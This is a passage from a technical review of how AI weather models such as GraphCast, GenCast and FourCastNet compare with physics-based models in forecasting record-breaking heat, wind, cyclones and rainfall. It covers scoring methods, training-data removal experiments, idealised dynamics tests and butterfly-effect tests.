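Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less, y is the actual outcome, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. When the forecast is a single value, the CRPS is the size of the error. The threshold-weighted CRPS uses the same formula but includes only values of z above a chosen threshold, such as the old record.

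For example, suppose the record is 40 degrees and an ensemble of four forecasts gives 38, 39, 41 and 42. If the temperature reaches 43, the forecast probability of staying below z is 0.5 for z between 40 and 41 degrees, 0.75 between 41 and 42, and 1 between 42 and 43. The threshold-weighted score is 0.5² + 0.75² + 1², or 1.81. If the temperature reaches only 37, the score is 0.5² + 0.25², or 0.31, because two of the forecasts were above the record. An ensemble with all its forecasts below 40 would score 3 in the first case and 0 in the second. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the extremist forecast again scored worst, at 0.575 compared with 0.018 for the best forecast.

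These scores can also be used to compare deterministic models if their forecasts are first converted into probabilities. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) did this for 2020 in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. For each model and place, they replaced each forecast with the range of outcomes that had followed similar forecasts, requiring only that a higher forecast never lead to a lower range. After this correction, GraphCast scored better than HRES on monthly records of pressure, temperature, wind and rainfall at every lead time tested. GraphCast's forecasts therefore contained more information about records than HRES's, even where the forecast values were too low.

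Biegert and colleagues fitted the correction to 2020, the same year they scored, so the scores do not test extrapolation. The corrected forecasts could include that year's records because the fit had already used them, and a forecaster working in advance would not have those data. When the team instead corrected the 2020 forecasts of Pangu-Weather and HRES using data from 2018 and 2019, the ranking largely held for the most extreme 1 per cent of values, but the corrected forecasts generally lost more accuracy at more extreme thresholds.

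They also describe a parallel study of records in 2022, in which HRES and three AI models had the same starting data and reference. Scoring only the observed records favoured HRES. With the correction, HRES did best at short lead times but no longer consistently beat the AI models. The AI models mostly missed records, while HRES mostly gave false alarms. They attribute the change in ranking mainly to systematic errors in the forecast values rather than to differences in how well the models distinguish extreme days from ordinary ones.

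### Ensembles against ensembles

Probabilistic models need no such conversion. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, GenCast and the newer WeatherNext 2, with the IFS ensemble. They used forecasts of land temperatures in 2022, made 12 hours to five days ahead on a 0.25-degree grid. A record was any value above the ERA5 maximum from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour. All the forecasts started from ECMWF's operational analyses, and the team judged them against HRES-fc0.

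Weather services usually correct raw ensembles statistically before they issue forecasts, so Wessel and colleagues also tested a corrected version of the IFS ensemble. They fitted the correction to forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

| | Records above every member of the ensemble | Records that occurred per record forecast, 3 days ahead | Improvement in Brier score for records, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
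| IFS ensemble | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| Corrected IFS ensemble | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | about 0.97 | 24% |

In London on 19 July 2022, for example, the temperature was higher than any of the 50 members of the IFS ensemble had forecast, either 36 or 12 hours ahead. Both AI ensembles, especially GenCast, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value.

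The share of records above every ensemble member is calculated only from days on which a record occurred, so the forecaster's dilemma applies to it too. The corrected IFS ensemble missed as few records as WeatherNext 2, but partly because it forecast too many. WeatherNext 2's low miss rate is much more convincing because the model also forecast records at about the right rate and had the better Brier score.

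The IFS ensemble did worse partly because it was overconfident, a familiar problem in forecasts of surface temperature. At short lead times, its spread was only 65 to 70 per cent as large as it should have been given its typical error. The statistical correction closed more than half of the gap in Brier score between it and WeatherNext 2. The comparison therefore shows that the AI ensembles gave better probabilities in 2022, but it doesn't show that the equations in the IFS handle record heat badly.

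Wessel and colleagues also found that on record days, HRES was above the average of the IFS ensemble more than 80 per cent of the time. They attribute this to the fact that a single run does not shrink towards the average. But an ideal single run should be above the average on only about half of such days, because its random departures from the average are unrelated to the outcome. HRES's finer grid and the use of its own starting analyses as the reference probably explain some of the excess.

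The results again depended on the reference dataset. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 records in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 in both. When scored against ERA5, the two AI ensembles lost most of their advantage, and the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. By contrast, an older version of GenCast, trained on ERA5 and started from it, beat the IFS ensemble for 2020 when scored against ERA5 but came last when scored against HRES-fc0.

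Wessel and colleagues therefore turned to measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS ensemble's Brier score for records by 10 per cent at 72 hours and 19 per cent at 84 hours. Station measurements are better evidence than either analysis, although both analyses use station data. The AI models also look worse against the stations than against the analyses, since 50 to 52 per cent of the station records were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the IFS ensemble. Some misses are inevitable because a station measures one spot, while a grid cell represents an area up to 28 kilometres wide.

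### Records broken by a wide margin

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested whether the advantage persists when records are broken by larger margins. They compared the IFS ensemble's forecasts over land in 2022 with those of four AI ensembles: WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. They took the existing records from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2021 and measured how far each new record exceeded the old one, in units of the year-to-year standard deviation of the monthly extremes at that place.

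Two days ahead, the AI ensembles improved on the IFS ensemble's threshold-weighted CRPS by 18 to 34 per cent for heat records and 34 to 41 per cent for cold records. At ten days, the gains were 2 to 10 per cent for heat and 9 to 17 per cent for cold. The results for wind were weaker. Three of the models improved the two-day score by 16 to 19 per cent, but GenCast-mini was 29 per cent worse than the IFS ensemble. For wind records broken by two standard deviations, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were slightly worse than the IFS ensemble at ten days, and only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead at every lead time.

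For heat, the AI ensembles' advantage grew with the margin. At two standard deviations beyond the record, they scored 55 to 62 per cent better than the IFS ensemble two days ahead. Most of this gain came from days on which no such record occurred, so the result conflicts less with Zhang and colleagues' finding than it appears to. The IFS ensemble forecast these extreme records 8.3 times as often as they happened in ERA5, and the AI ensembles scored better largely by giving fewer false alarms. Only 28 cases exceeded the threshold, counting each grid cell and time separately, and on those WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18 per cent worse than the IFS ensemble's.

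Neither figure is conclusive. Looking only at the 28 cases favours the IFS ensemble, because it forecast so many records. The full score may favour the AI models, because the thresholds come from ERA5 and the IFS ensemble has a somewhat different climate. Wessel and colleagues, however, found that the IFS ensemble forecast too few records when they judged it against HRES-fc0 and included narrowly broken records.

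The evidence is clearer for cold. In the 203 cases that broke a cold record by two standard deviations, WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted score was 0.38 degrees, compared with 0.74 for the IFS ensemble (lower is better). The AI model also scored better overall, despite slightly larger penalties for false alarms.

### What remains of the claim

Deterministic AI forecasts are often too mild when a record is about to be broken, so anyone who compares them directly with a warning threshold will miss events. The concern is greatest for wind. Two days ahead, HRES forecast 43 per cent of the wind records in each reference dataset. GraphCast forecast 22 per cent of those in ERA5 and 13 per cent of those in HRES-fc0, though it also gave far fewer false alarms. Similarly, in the case studies of European windstorms, AI models placed the storms well but made the winds too weak.

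HRES forecasts record temperatures better than the AI models only with some choices of reference data. The evidence for a structural limit on extrapolation is weaker still, because an ideal average forecast would show the same growing shortfall. Contrary to expectation, probabilistic AI models have so far not had similar trouble with local heat and cold records. According to Physics World, the team behind the original study is now evaluating probabilistic models too.

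The review by Messori and colleagues still concludes that physics-based models have the advantage on record-breaking events, but it covers only peer-reviewed studies and so leaves out the two October preprints. Wessel and colleagues say that limits on extrapolation did not make the AI forecasts of record heat worse than those of the IFS ensemble, but that their result does not rule out such limits.

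### One year and one variable at a time

Both replies use ensemble forecasts from a single year, which had far fewer independent events than records. At 50 degrees latitude, the median heat event in ExtremePhysBench would cover about 3,600 grid cells of the size Zhang and colleagues used. If each cell broke its record once a day for five days, nine such heatwaves would account for nearly all the heat records of 2020. Wessel and colleagues allow for some of the dependence between records in their uncertainty ranges, but they can't show how the models would do in a year with different weather patterns.

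The studies also score surface temperature and wind separately. These scores would not reveal a forecast that got a record temperature right but whose pressure, humidity and winds aloft were inconsistent with each other. Temperature is one of the easier variables to forecast because it varies smoothly from place to place. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to tropical cyclones and extreme rainfall. Van Velthoven and colleagues used a grid too coarse to represent local peaks or gusts.

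A local record may not be new to a global model, which can learn from other regions and seasons. A temperature that breaks the May record in one place may be common there in July. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless treat every record as outside the training distribution, because one input is outside its previous range at that grid cell. A model's training data may also include similar weather from years after the baseline used to define records. WeatherNext 2's training data for the 2022 forecasts ran to 2021, while Wessel and colleagues used a baseline ending in 2017. Some of the records they counted may therefore have had precedents in the training data at the same place and time of year.

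If local records are often familiar weather in a new place, then both the success of the AI ensembles and the failures that Zhang and colleagues reported provide little evidence about whether AI models can handle weather that is new everywhere.

### Why average scores cannot settle the tail

More years of data would help with records that are broken often, but average scores still could not establish how a model treats the far tail, meaning the most extreme values its forecasts allow for. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove this for a broad class of tail properties in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*.

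One of these properties is the upper endpoint, the highest value that a distribution allows. Suppose distribution A allows temperatures up to 45 degrees and distribution B up to 50. A mixture that follows B with probability λ and A otherwise has an upper endpoint of 50, however small λ is, as long as it is not zero. Brehmer and Strokorb call any property with this pattern a max-functional:

T(λB + (1 − λ)A) = max(T(A), T(B))

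Another example, for distributions with heavy tails, is the extreme value index, which describes how slowly the probability of ever larger values dies away.

Their first result is that no score can reliably reward a forecaster for stating such a property correctly. Suppose one could. Then the answer "45" would have a better expected score than "50" if temperatures follow A, and a worse one if they follow B. For a mixture, the difference between the two expected scores changes linearly as λ goes from 0 to 1, so it is zero at some point in between. The two answers tie there even though only 50 is correct, which contradicts the assumption that the score always favours the correct answer.

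Asking for the whole distribution instead of a single number does not solve the problem. Let S(F, G) be the expected score of forecast F when the truth is G, with lower scores being better. If the truth is A and the forecaster issues the mixture, the expected loss from the mistake is at most

λ/(1 − λ) × [S(A, B) − S(B, B)]

The term in square brackets is fixed, so a small enough λ makes the loss arbitrarily small, even though the forecast's upper endpoint is still wrong by five degrees. This holds for every proper score, including the threshold-weighted CRPS.

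A model that treats a rare event as impossible can get almost the same Brier score as one that gives it the correct probability. Suppose a heatwave has a true probability of one in 10,000 on each occasion, and a model treats it as impossible. Over a million forecasts, about 100 such heatwaves will occur. The model's total Brier score will be about 100, and that of a model with the correct probability will be about 99.99. A difference of 0.01 would be too small to detect among the models' other errors. Anyone who looked at the 100 heatwaves would see at once that the first model was wrong, but this check is only possible once such events have happened.

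The October results are still useful despite the theorem, because thousands of cases exceed the old record and a difference of 20 or 30 per cent in a proper score is informative. But the theorem means that a good score there cannot show that a model gives realistic probabilities to a heatwave ten degrees beyond the record. The same limit applies to the IFS ensemble, although its equations give a separate reason to expect reasonable behaviour that far out. For an AI model, that evidence has to come from experiments that deliberately put it in conditions it has not met.

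## Experiments that remove events from the training data

Researchers can make sure that a kind of event is new to a model by deleting every example of it from the training data and retraining the model from scratch. They can then test the model on real events of that kind.

These experiments also need a second copy of the model, trained in the same way on data that still include the events. Both copies smooth their forecasts and are checked against the same reference data, so if only the copy trained without the events fails, their absence is the likely cause. The comparisons of HRES with AI models on record-breaking days had no such control.

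Messori and colleagues describe an early experiment of this kind from 2019, in which Scher and Messori used Lorenz's toy system of three equations. A neural network trained on all of the system's states reproduced it almost perfectly, but did very poorly on any part that the researchers had removed from the training data.

### Training FourCastNet without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did the same with a full weather model. They used the original FourCastNet, which forecasts in six-hour steps, and asked whether it could forecast the strongest tropical cyclones when its training data included only weak ones.

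Meteorologists rank these storms from Category 1 to Category 5 by wind speed. Sun and colleagues instead used the central pressure in ERA5, which is lower in stronger storms. They took 988 hectopascals as the rough upper limit for Categories 3 to 5, and counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure stayed below 970 hectopascals for at least 12 hours. They then built five training sets from the data for 1979 to 2015.

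| Version | Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Rand | A random quarter of the samples, none with a major cyclone | About the same as Full |
| noTC | Every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, also about a quarter | Much too weak |
| noWP | Samples with such pressures in the tropical western Pacific | Some skill in the western Pacific |
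| noNA | Samples with such pressures in the tropical North Atlantic | Some skill in the North Atlantic |

Rand shows whether a smaller training set is harmful in itself. The team trained each version five times from different random starting values, producing 25 networks, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Every network made 51 forecasts of each storm from slightly different starting conditions, so each version had 255 forecasts for each storm.

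One of the storms was Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 kilometres per hour within a day in September 2023. In almost all the Full and Rand forecasts, the storm's pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, although the forecasts lagged about a day behind the real storm. In all the noTC forecasts, Lee weakened at first and then strengthened very slowly. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report in *SIAM News* that the pressure in these forecasts never dropped below 980 hectopascals, whereas it reached 960 in ERA5. All five noTC networks wrongly forecast a moderate storm, so checking whether separately trained copies disagreed would not have given a warning here.

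The other storms followed the same pattern. noTC forecasts that began a day before a storm crossed 988 hectopascals had some skill for about a day. The strengthening then slowed sharply, and the pressure barely fell below 980. In forecasts that began a day after the crossing, noTC weakened the storm towards pressures found in its training data. A few forecasts reached 970, but only because they had become numerically unstable.

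### Which other storms helped

The training data for noTC still contained many mid-latitude storms with central pressures below 988 hectopascals, but these did not help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones.

Sun and colleagues attribute this to physical differences between the two kinds of storm. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from the heat released when water vapour condenses, and its strongest winds are near the centre. A mid-latitude storm gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and its winds are arranged differently. In the tropics, winds increase markedly as pressure falls below about 1,000 hectopascals. In the middle latitudes, wind speed is much less closely related to pressure, and very low pressure often occurs with light winds. A network that predicts the whole atmospheric state therefore learns little about one kind of storm from the other, even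 when their central pressures match.

If this explanation is right, training on strong tropical cyclones in one ocean should improve forecasts in another, and it did. The noWP and noNA versions did much better than noTC in the basins where their training data contained no strong cyclones. They predicted that every storm tested there would strengthen, and many of their forecasts had pressures well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, noWP did about as well as Full.

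Sun and colleagues suggest that these versions did worse than Full because they were trained on fewer strong cyclones. This is plausible for noWP, because the western Pacific accounted for about 51 per cent of the samples removed to make noTC. But the North Atlantic accounted for only about 9 per cent, so noNA still had most of the strong cyclones. Part of what FourCastNet learns about cyclones may therefore be tied to location, but this is uncertain because the Atlantic test contained only four storms.

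### What ordinary tests would have missed

Ordinary tests would not have revealed noTC's failure. In *Supporting Information* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), Full, Rand and noTC have similar errors in the large-scale pressure pattern and winds, both globally and in the tropics. They forecast the pressure of Category 1 and 2 cyclones about equally well. Even their track errors for the Category 5 storms are similar, because the broad winds that steer a cyclone are not rare.

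Such failures barely change global scores because a cyclone covers very little of the globe. Suppose a forecast makes the pressure 20 hectopascals too high everywhere within 200 kilometres of a storm's centre, and the typical error elsewhere is 3 hectopascals. The affected area is about 0.025 per cent of the globe, so the global root-mean-square error rises from 3 to about 3.02, and only on days when such a storm exists.

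noTC did about as well as Full on ordinary weather and weak cyclones, so even hundreds of case studies of such events would have given researchers almost no reason to prefer Full for forecasting a Category 5 storm.

A successful forecast of one strong storm does not establish that a model can handle unfamiliar conditions. *FourCastNet* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, shows it predicting the rapid deepening of Hurricane Michael, which grew from a tropical depression to Category 5 in roughly 72 hours in 2018. Michael was not in the training data, but other strong hurricanes were. The removal experiment suggests that such a forecast depends on having seen comparable storms, which the case study could not show.

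A check of physical balance would not have identified the worse model either. Sun and colleagues tested gradient-wind balance about 5.5 kilometres up, where the Category 5 storms in ERA5 satisfy it closely. In forecasts from both Full and noTC, the balance failed within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The winds implied by the pressure field had about the right strength but peaked too far out. Within the uncertainty, Full was no better balanced than noTC, although it forecast the storms' strength far better.

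The same result weakens the case for adding physical constraints to the training, a popular remedy. If lost balance had caused noTC's failure, Full should have been clearly better balanced than noTC, but it wasn't. Sun and colleagues conclude that the main cause was the lack of comparably strong storms in the training data, and that enforcing gradient-wind balance might not help.

*Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tested an AI ocean model on simulated conditions from 6,000 years ago. Here too, improvements in common measures such as mean squared error during training did not guarantee better results in the new conditions.

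### The Dubai rainfall and translocation

FourCastNet's partial success across oceans suggests how a model might forecast a local record without being able to go beyond its training data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) investigated this for the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a square 100 kilometres wide reached 60 millimetres in 12 hours, compared with a previous maximum of 33 in the training data. The paper estimates that so much rain falls there about once in 150 years, but the uncertainty range is 38 to 140,000 years.

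GraphCast and AIFS both forecast a peak of more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. GraphCast forecast more than 40 millimetres eight days ahead, and AIFS had comparable skill at seven to eight days. FuXi got the timing right but forecast only about 25 millimetres five days ahead. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event well, so the case does not show an advantage for AI.

Sun and colleagues compare translocation, where a model learns from similar events in other regions, with extrapolation, where it predicts the effects of an unprecedented event from weaker ones nearby. They call an event a regional gray swan if similar events elsewhere were at least as strong, and a global gray swan if it is stronger than any similar event in the training data.

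The Dubai storm was a mid-latitude low that drew moist air northwards. Neither the wind nor the humidity was unprecedented for Dubai, but together they carried more moisture north than at any time in the local training data. Between 20 and 50 degrees north, however, the training data include many storms of the same kind with as much rain or more.

To test whether GraphCast had used them, the team altered the rainfall data for 2008 to 2017. Wherever a similar storm had brought heavy rain outside the Dubai area, they capped the rain at 15 millimetres per six hours, or 30 per 12 hours. They left the data for Dubai unchanged and briefly retrained GraphCast on the altered data. Its forecast for the Dubai storm fell to just above 30 millimetres, although it still predicted the right circulation. Across 72 other forecasts from 2024, its global scores barely changed.

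This is good evidence that GraphCast applies what it learns in other regions to Dubai, but it does not show that the original model needed those distant storms. The FourCastNet team deleted samples, whereas the Dubai team kept the storms and gave them false rainfall. A network retrained on data in which strong moist inflow brings at most 30 millimetres of rain will probably forecast about 30 for Dubai, even if it could extrapolate before. A stricter test would delete the distant storms and train GraphCast from scratch, which the Dubai team considered too expensive. The published comparison also lacks a copy of GraphCast retrained in the same way on unaltered rainfall.

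The study's evidence against extrapolation is weaker. Sun and colleagues took the five heaviest rainfall events from similar storms between 2020 and 2023, each with more than 90 millimetres in 12 hours. Five days ahead, GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 millimetres, although its training data contained a similar storm with 126 millimetres. GraphCast falls this far short even within the range of its training data, so smoothing could hide any ability to extrapolate, as the team acknowledges. FuXi shows how strong smoothing can be. One day ahead, it forecast 44 millimetres for Dubai, well above the local record, though the event was just as unfamiliar to the model as it had been four days earlier.

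Wessel and colleagues found that AI models forecast local heat records well. Translocation may also partly explain this result, though they did not retrain the models to test that. Researchers therefore have to search all of a model's training data for similar events before concluding that it extrapolated.

### Generating a storm and forecasting one

A study of Texas rainfall seems at first to contradict the FourCastNet result. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) built StormGen, a neural network that takes the first hours of a storm's rainfall and generates many possible continuations. They withheld the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, then generated 32 continuations for each.

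For a typical withheld storm, 34.4 per cent of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rainfall. This share did not fall systematically for more severe storms. StormGen also generated 64 possible storms from a single hour of Harvey's rain. Their median rainfall over the next 24 hours in two river catchments north of central Houston was 268 millimetres, compared with 168 millimetres in the reference data.

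But the researchers instructed StormGen to generate an extreme storm, using a description based on the training data. A forecast model gets no such instruction and must predict from the state of the atmosphere whether a storm will become extreme, which noTC failed to do. StormGen's input doesn't include wind, temperature or pressure. If the same instruction would also make it generate an equally violent storm from the first hours of an ordinary one, its output could not be used to tell in advance that Harvey was different. The withheld-storm test does not count such false alarms.

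The withheld storms may also have been more like the training data than they sound. The boundary depended on both duration and peak rainfall, so the training data could still contain storms that were equally intense but shorter. StormGen may therefore have combined features from its training data in a new way. This is useful for planners who want to test a drainage system against a wider range of storms. Tsao and colleagues caution that StormGen's storms tend to be too long and too wet, and that the model needs calibration before anyone uses it to estimate how often such storms occur.

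The illustrative test of whether generated storms fill gaps in a short flood record used altered versions of historical storms instead of StormGen's output, so it does not yet provide evidence about StormGen.

Forecast models can generate extreme storms too. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) that would make a weather model turn it towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. Unless the model is right about storms beyond the historical record, this result doesn't show that the real atmosphere could produce such a storm.

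### How far the FourCastNet result carries

Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet because it was publicly available for training and took relatively little computation to train. Each of the 25 networks still took a week on four graphics processors, or about 700 days of processor time in total. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same difficulty with events absent from their training data, because these models also learn to predict the next state from past ones. This is reasonable, but they have not tested it on other models.

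The way the team removed cyclones from the training data may have made noTC's failure worse. To avoid training the network to predict strong cyclones, the team also removed the two samples before each one. Suppose half of storms at 990 hectopascals deepen to 986 within six hours, and the other half weaken to 992. Only the weakening storms would remain in the training data. Unless the surrounding weather differed between the two groups, the network would learn that storms at 990 always weaken. This could partly explain why its forecasts stalled near the threshold.

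The team also added random noise to the inputs during training, which they found essential for stable forecasts. A network trained this way learns to correct inputs that are implausible given its training data. A tropical pressure of 975 hectopascals was implausible given noTC's training data, so noTC may have corrected strong storms towards weaker ones. Full was trained with the same noise, but its training data included such pressures. Without these two effects, noTC might fail less badly, but it would still not forecast strong cyclones well.

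The noTC version also had to extrapolate a long way, from Category 2 to Category 5, and its forecasts went about 8 hectopascals beyond its tropical training limit. In the Dubai study, Sun and colleagues describe the earlier result as a lack of substantial extrapolation, which doesn't rule out smaller steps. Models in use today have already trained on Category 5 storms, and the next record may exceed the old one by only a little. An experiment that removed only storms below 970 hectopascals would be closer to that situation.

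Newer models forecast cyclones better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models outperformed the IFS ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than globally. But these models were trained on a full historical record, so their results do not show how they would perform if the strongest storms were removed from it. The most needed experiment now is a removal test on a probabilistic model, because smoothing would interfere less with the result.

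Another limitation is that the experiment tested storms only as they appear in ERA5, which is coarse. One of the 20 storms never existed and came from an error in the physics-based model behind ERA5. Coarse data may still be enough to forecast intensity. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which also trained on a database of historical cyclones. Its inputs were far coarser than those of regional models, but its forecasts of track, strength and size were as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day later.

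The result may not apply to other hazards either. Sun and colleagues think some kinds of extreme weather could be learned from weaker examples. Heatwaves may be one, because the wind carries warm air in much the same way in moderate and severe events, but testing this would take a separate removal experiment. Less demanding experiments may help researchers decide what to test. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) trained climate emulators, fast neural-network substitutes for parts of a climate model, on the cooler season and tested them on the warmer one. Where the warming signal was strong enough, the results helped predict how emulators trained on data from 1979 to 1988 would perform on data from 2019 to 2025.

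## Idealised experiments on a model's dynamics

In an idealised experiment, researchers start a trained model from an artificial state for which theory predicts the atmosphere's response, and check whether the forecast agrees. Such a state never occurs in nature, so the model cannot have memorised what follows it. Unlike a test that removes storms from the training data, the experiment doesn't require weeks of computing to retrain the model, or real storms of the kind removed.

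### An atmosphere that stands still

Hakim and Masanam first posted four such tests of Pangu-Weather in 2023. They began from the average winter or late-summer state in ERA5, which is smoother than any single day in the training data. A forecast from an average state normally drifts away from it, so they removed the drift at every step:

x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

Here x̄ is the average state, N is the network and f is any extra forcing. If Pangu-Weather lowers the average pressure at one location from 1,010 to 1,008 hectopascals in one step, the term in square brackets adds the 2 hectopascals back. With no forcing and no disturbance, the artificial atmosphere never changes, so any change after the researchers add a disturbance is the network's response to it.

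Hakim and Masanam kept each disturbance local, because physics limits how fast its effects can spread. Nothing in Pangu-Weather's training imposes such a limit, and they expected a local change to alter the forecast all over the globe at once. This did not happen in any of the four tests.

### Four tests of Pangu-Weather

The first test warmed the air over the tropical western Pacific by 0.1 degrees a day. As theory going back to the 1960s predicts, winds along the equator converged on the heated region, and a pair of rotating circulations formed at its western end, one in each hemisphere. A chain of alternating highs and lows also spread into the middle latitudes over 20 days. It was stronger in the northern hemisphere, as expected in northern winter, when the jet stream there guides such waves better.

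For the second test, Hakim and Masanam placed a dip in the pressure field about 5.5 kilometres above the sea east of Japan, where many Pacific storms begin. Within two days, a surface low had formed to the east of the dip. By day four, the low was almost directly below the dip, as is typical of a mature storm, and new disturbances had spread as far as western North America. Smaller lows with warm centres formed behind the first, resembling the polar lows that are common over the North Pacific in winter. In the average summer atmosphere, the storm was much weaker and no polar lows formed.

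The third test used a similar dip, but at one height only and without the winds or temperatures that normally accompany it. The air should start to move and then turn until wind and pressure balance. After one hour, the wind blew into the dip at up to 5 metres per second, which is about right, since a slope of 100 metres in 1,000 kilometres accelerates resting air by 3.5 metres per second every hour. After three hours, the wind had reached 10 metres per second and turned clockwise. After six hours, it blew almost along the lines of equal height, and the dip had shrunk from 100 to 58 metres as its energy went into the wind. When the team moved the dip to the equator, where the Coriolis force vanishes, the wind turned more slowly, and in opposite directions on either side.

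The last test placed a weak low in the tropical Atlantic in late summer. Lows less than about 5 hectopascals deep did not develop, while deeper ones quickly intensified and followed the usual curved track of Atlantic hurricanes. Stronger storms moved further north, as theory predicts. The team then removed all the water vapour from the starting conditions of a run that had produced a rapidly growing storm, and this time the storm quickly decayed. Pangu-Weather has no explicit formula for the heat released by condensation, but its forecast still changed in the right direction when the moisture was removed.

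### How strong is this evidence?

Hakim and Masanam conclude that Pangu-Weather "encodes realistic physics" in all four experiments. The tests at least refute the idea that the network only stores whole weather maps and what followed them. They are also much harder to pass by accident than an ordinary forecast test, because a wrong model could fail in many visible ways.

However, the authors chose the tests subjectively and mostly judged the results by their general pattern. They also did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model. Theory suggests that a hurricane needs a starting disturbance of some minimum strength, but it does not determine whether the threshold in these conditions should be 3, 5 or 8 hectopascals. Matching runs in a physics-based model would at least have given a range for comparison.

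The starting states were also less unusual than they sound. For the cyclone and the hurricane, the team used ERA5 to calculate how all the other variables usually vary with pressure at the chosen point, so the disturbances had a natural structure. The unbalanced dip is a better test of unfamiliar conditions. The dry hurricane is unfamiliar too, but its decay has more than one possible explanation. Perfectly dry air is so unlike the training data that the network might weaken any storm in it, whether or not it had learned how moisture affects storms. Removing the moisture in stages, or only far from the storm, would help separate these explanations.

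Pangu-Weather's smooth response to the unbalanced dip raises a similar doubt. A physics-based model would respond with rapid oscillations that are hard to remove, and Hakim and Masanam count their absence as a practical advantage. But the real atmosphere also removes imbalance through fast waves. In the equatorial run, signals did travel outwards at about 20 metres per second, a typical speed for such waves in the tropics, so Pangu-Weather has learned some of this process, though it is hard to judge how much without a reference run.

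One AI model passing these tests does not show that others would. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) gave four models perfect values of one variable, such as temperature, partway through a 60-day forecast. In the real atmosphere the variables constrain each other, so correcting one should gradually improve the others. The models behaved very differently. Aurora and Prithvi WxC, two foundation models trained for general use, spread the correction sensibly to other variables, even in the tropics, where scientists had long assumed that this mostly fails. FourCastNet and GraphCast did this less convincingly.

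The hybrid model NeuralGCM has also been tested in a series of idealised experiments. According to *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026), it did about as well overall as current physics-based models but had several notable deficiencies. For example, its response to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, was stronger than observed.

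### The missing butterfly effect

Pangu-Weather fails a different idealised test, in which researchers start two forecasts from almost identical states and measure how fast the forecasts diverge. In 1969 Lorenz argued that errors in the smallest features of the weather spread to larger features so quickly that even a nearly perfect starting state could not extend forecasts much beyond two weeks. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it is a stronger claim than saying that small errors grow.

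If errors of every size doubled once a day, each thousandfold reduction in the starting error would add ten days to the forecast, without limit. Suppose instead that an error takes one day to spread from features 500 kilometres wide to features twice as wide, and that each halving of the width cuts this time to 63 per cent of its previous value, as a standard theory of turbulence predicts for small scales. Removing errors from ever smaller features then adds 0.63 days, 0.40 days, 0.25 days and so on. Including the first day, the total never exceeds 2.7 days, however good the observations become.

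In physics-based simulations, the fast growth of differences between two forecasts begins in thunderstorms and other areas of heavy rain, where a tiny difference can determine whether a cloud forms. Within 6 to 12 hours, the clouds in the two forecasts no longer match. Waves and outflow from the cloud tops then carry the differences into larger weather systems.

Selz and Craig (2023) compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, a German physics-based model. They ran five forecasts with each model from starting states that differed by only a thousandth of the normal uncertainty. The variance of the wind among the five forecasts rose enormously within hours in ICON but only tripled in three days in Pangu-Weather, by which time it was about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. The differences in wind speed among Pangu-Weather's forecasts were therefore about 300 times too small.

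Pangu-Weather did much better with starting errors of normal size. Its errors dipped on the first day, then grew at a realistic rate and in roughly the same places as ICON's. Every real forecast starts with errors of about that size, so case studies would be very unlikely to reveal the missing butterfly effect.

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig extended the test to six AI models. They checked six features of the butterfly effect, including whether the early growth is fast, whether it occurs where rain falls, and whether it implies a limit to predictability. Most AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), but they repeated some forecasts on ordinary processors (CPUs).

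| | Fast growth of tiny errors | Implied limit to forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| ICON | Yes, mainly where rain falls | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather, Aurora | No | None |
| FourCastNet | Weak on GPUs, absent on CPUs | Unclear on GPUs, none on CPUs |
| GenCast | Weak on GPUs, not run on CPUs | Unclear |
| NeuralGCM | Yes on GPUs, absent on CPUs | About 17 days on GPUs, none on CPUs |
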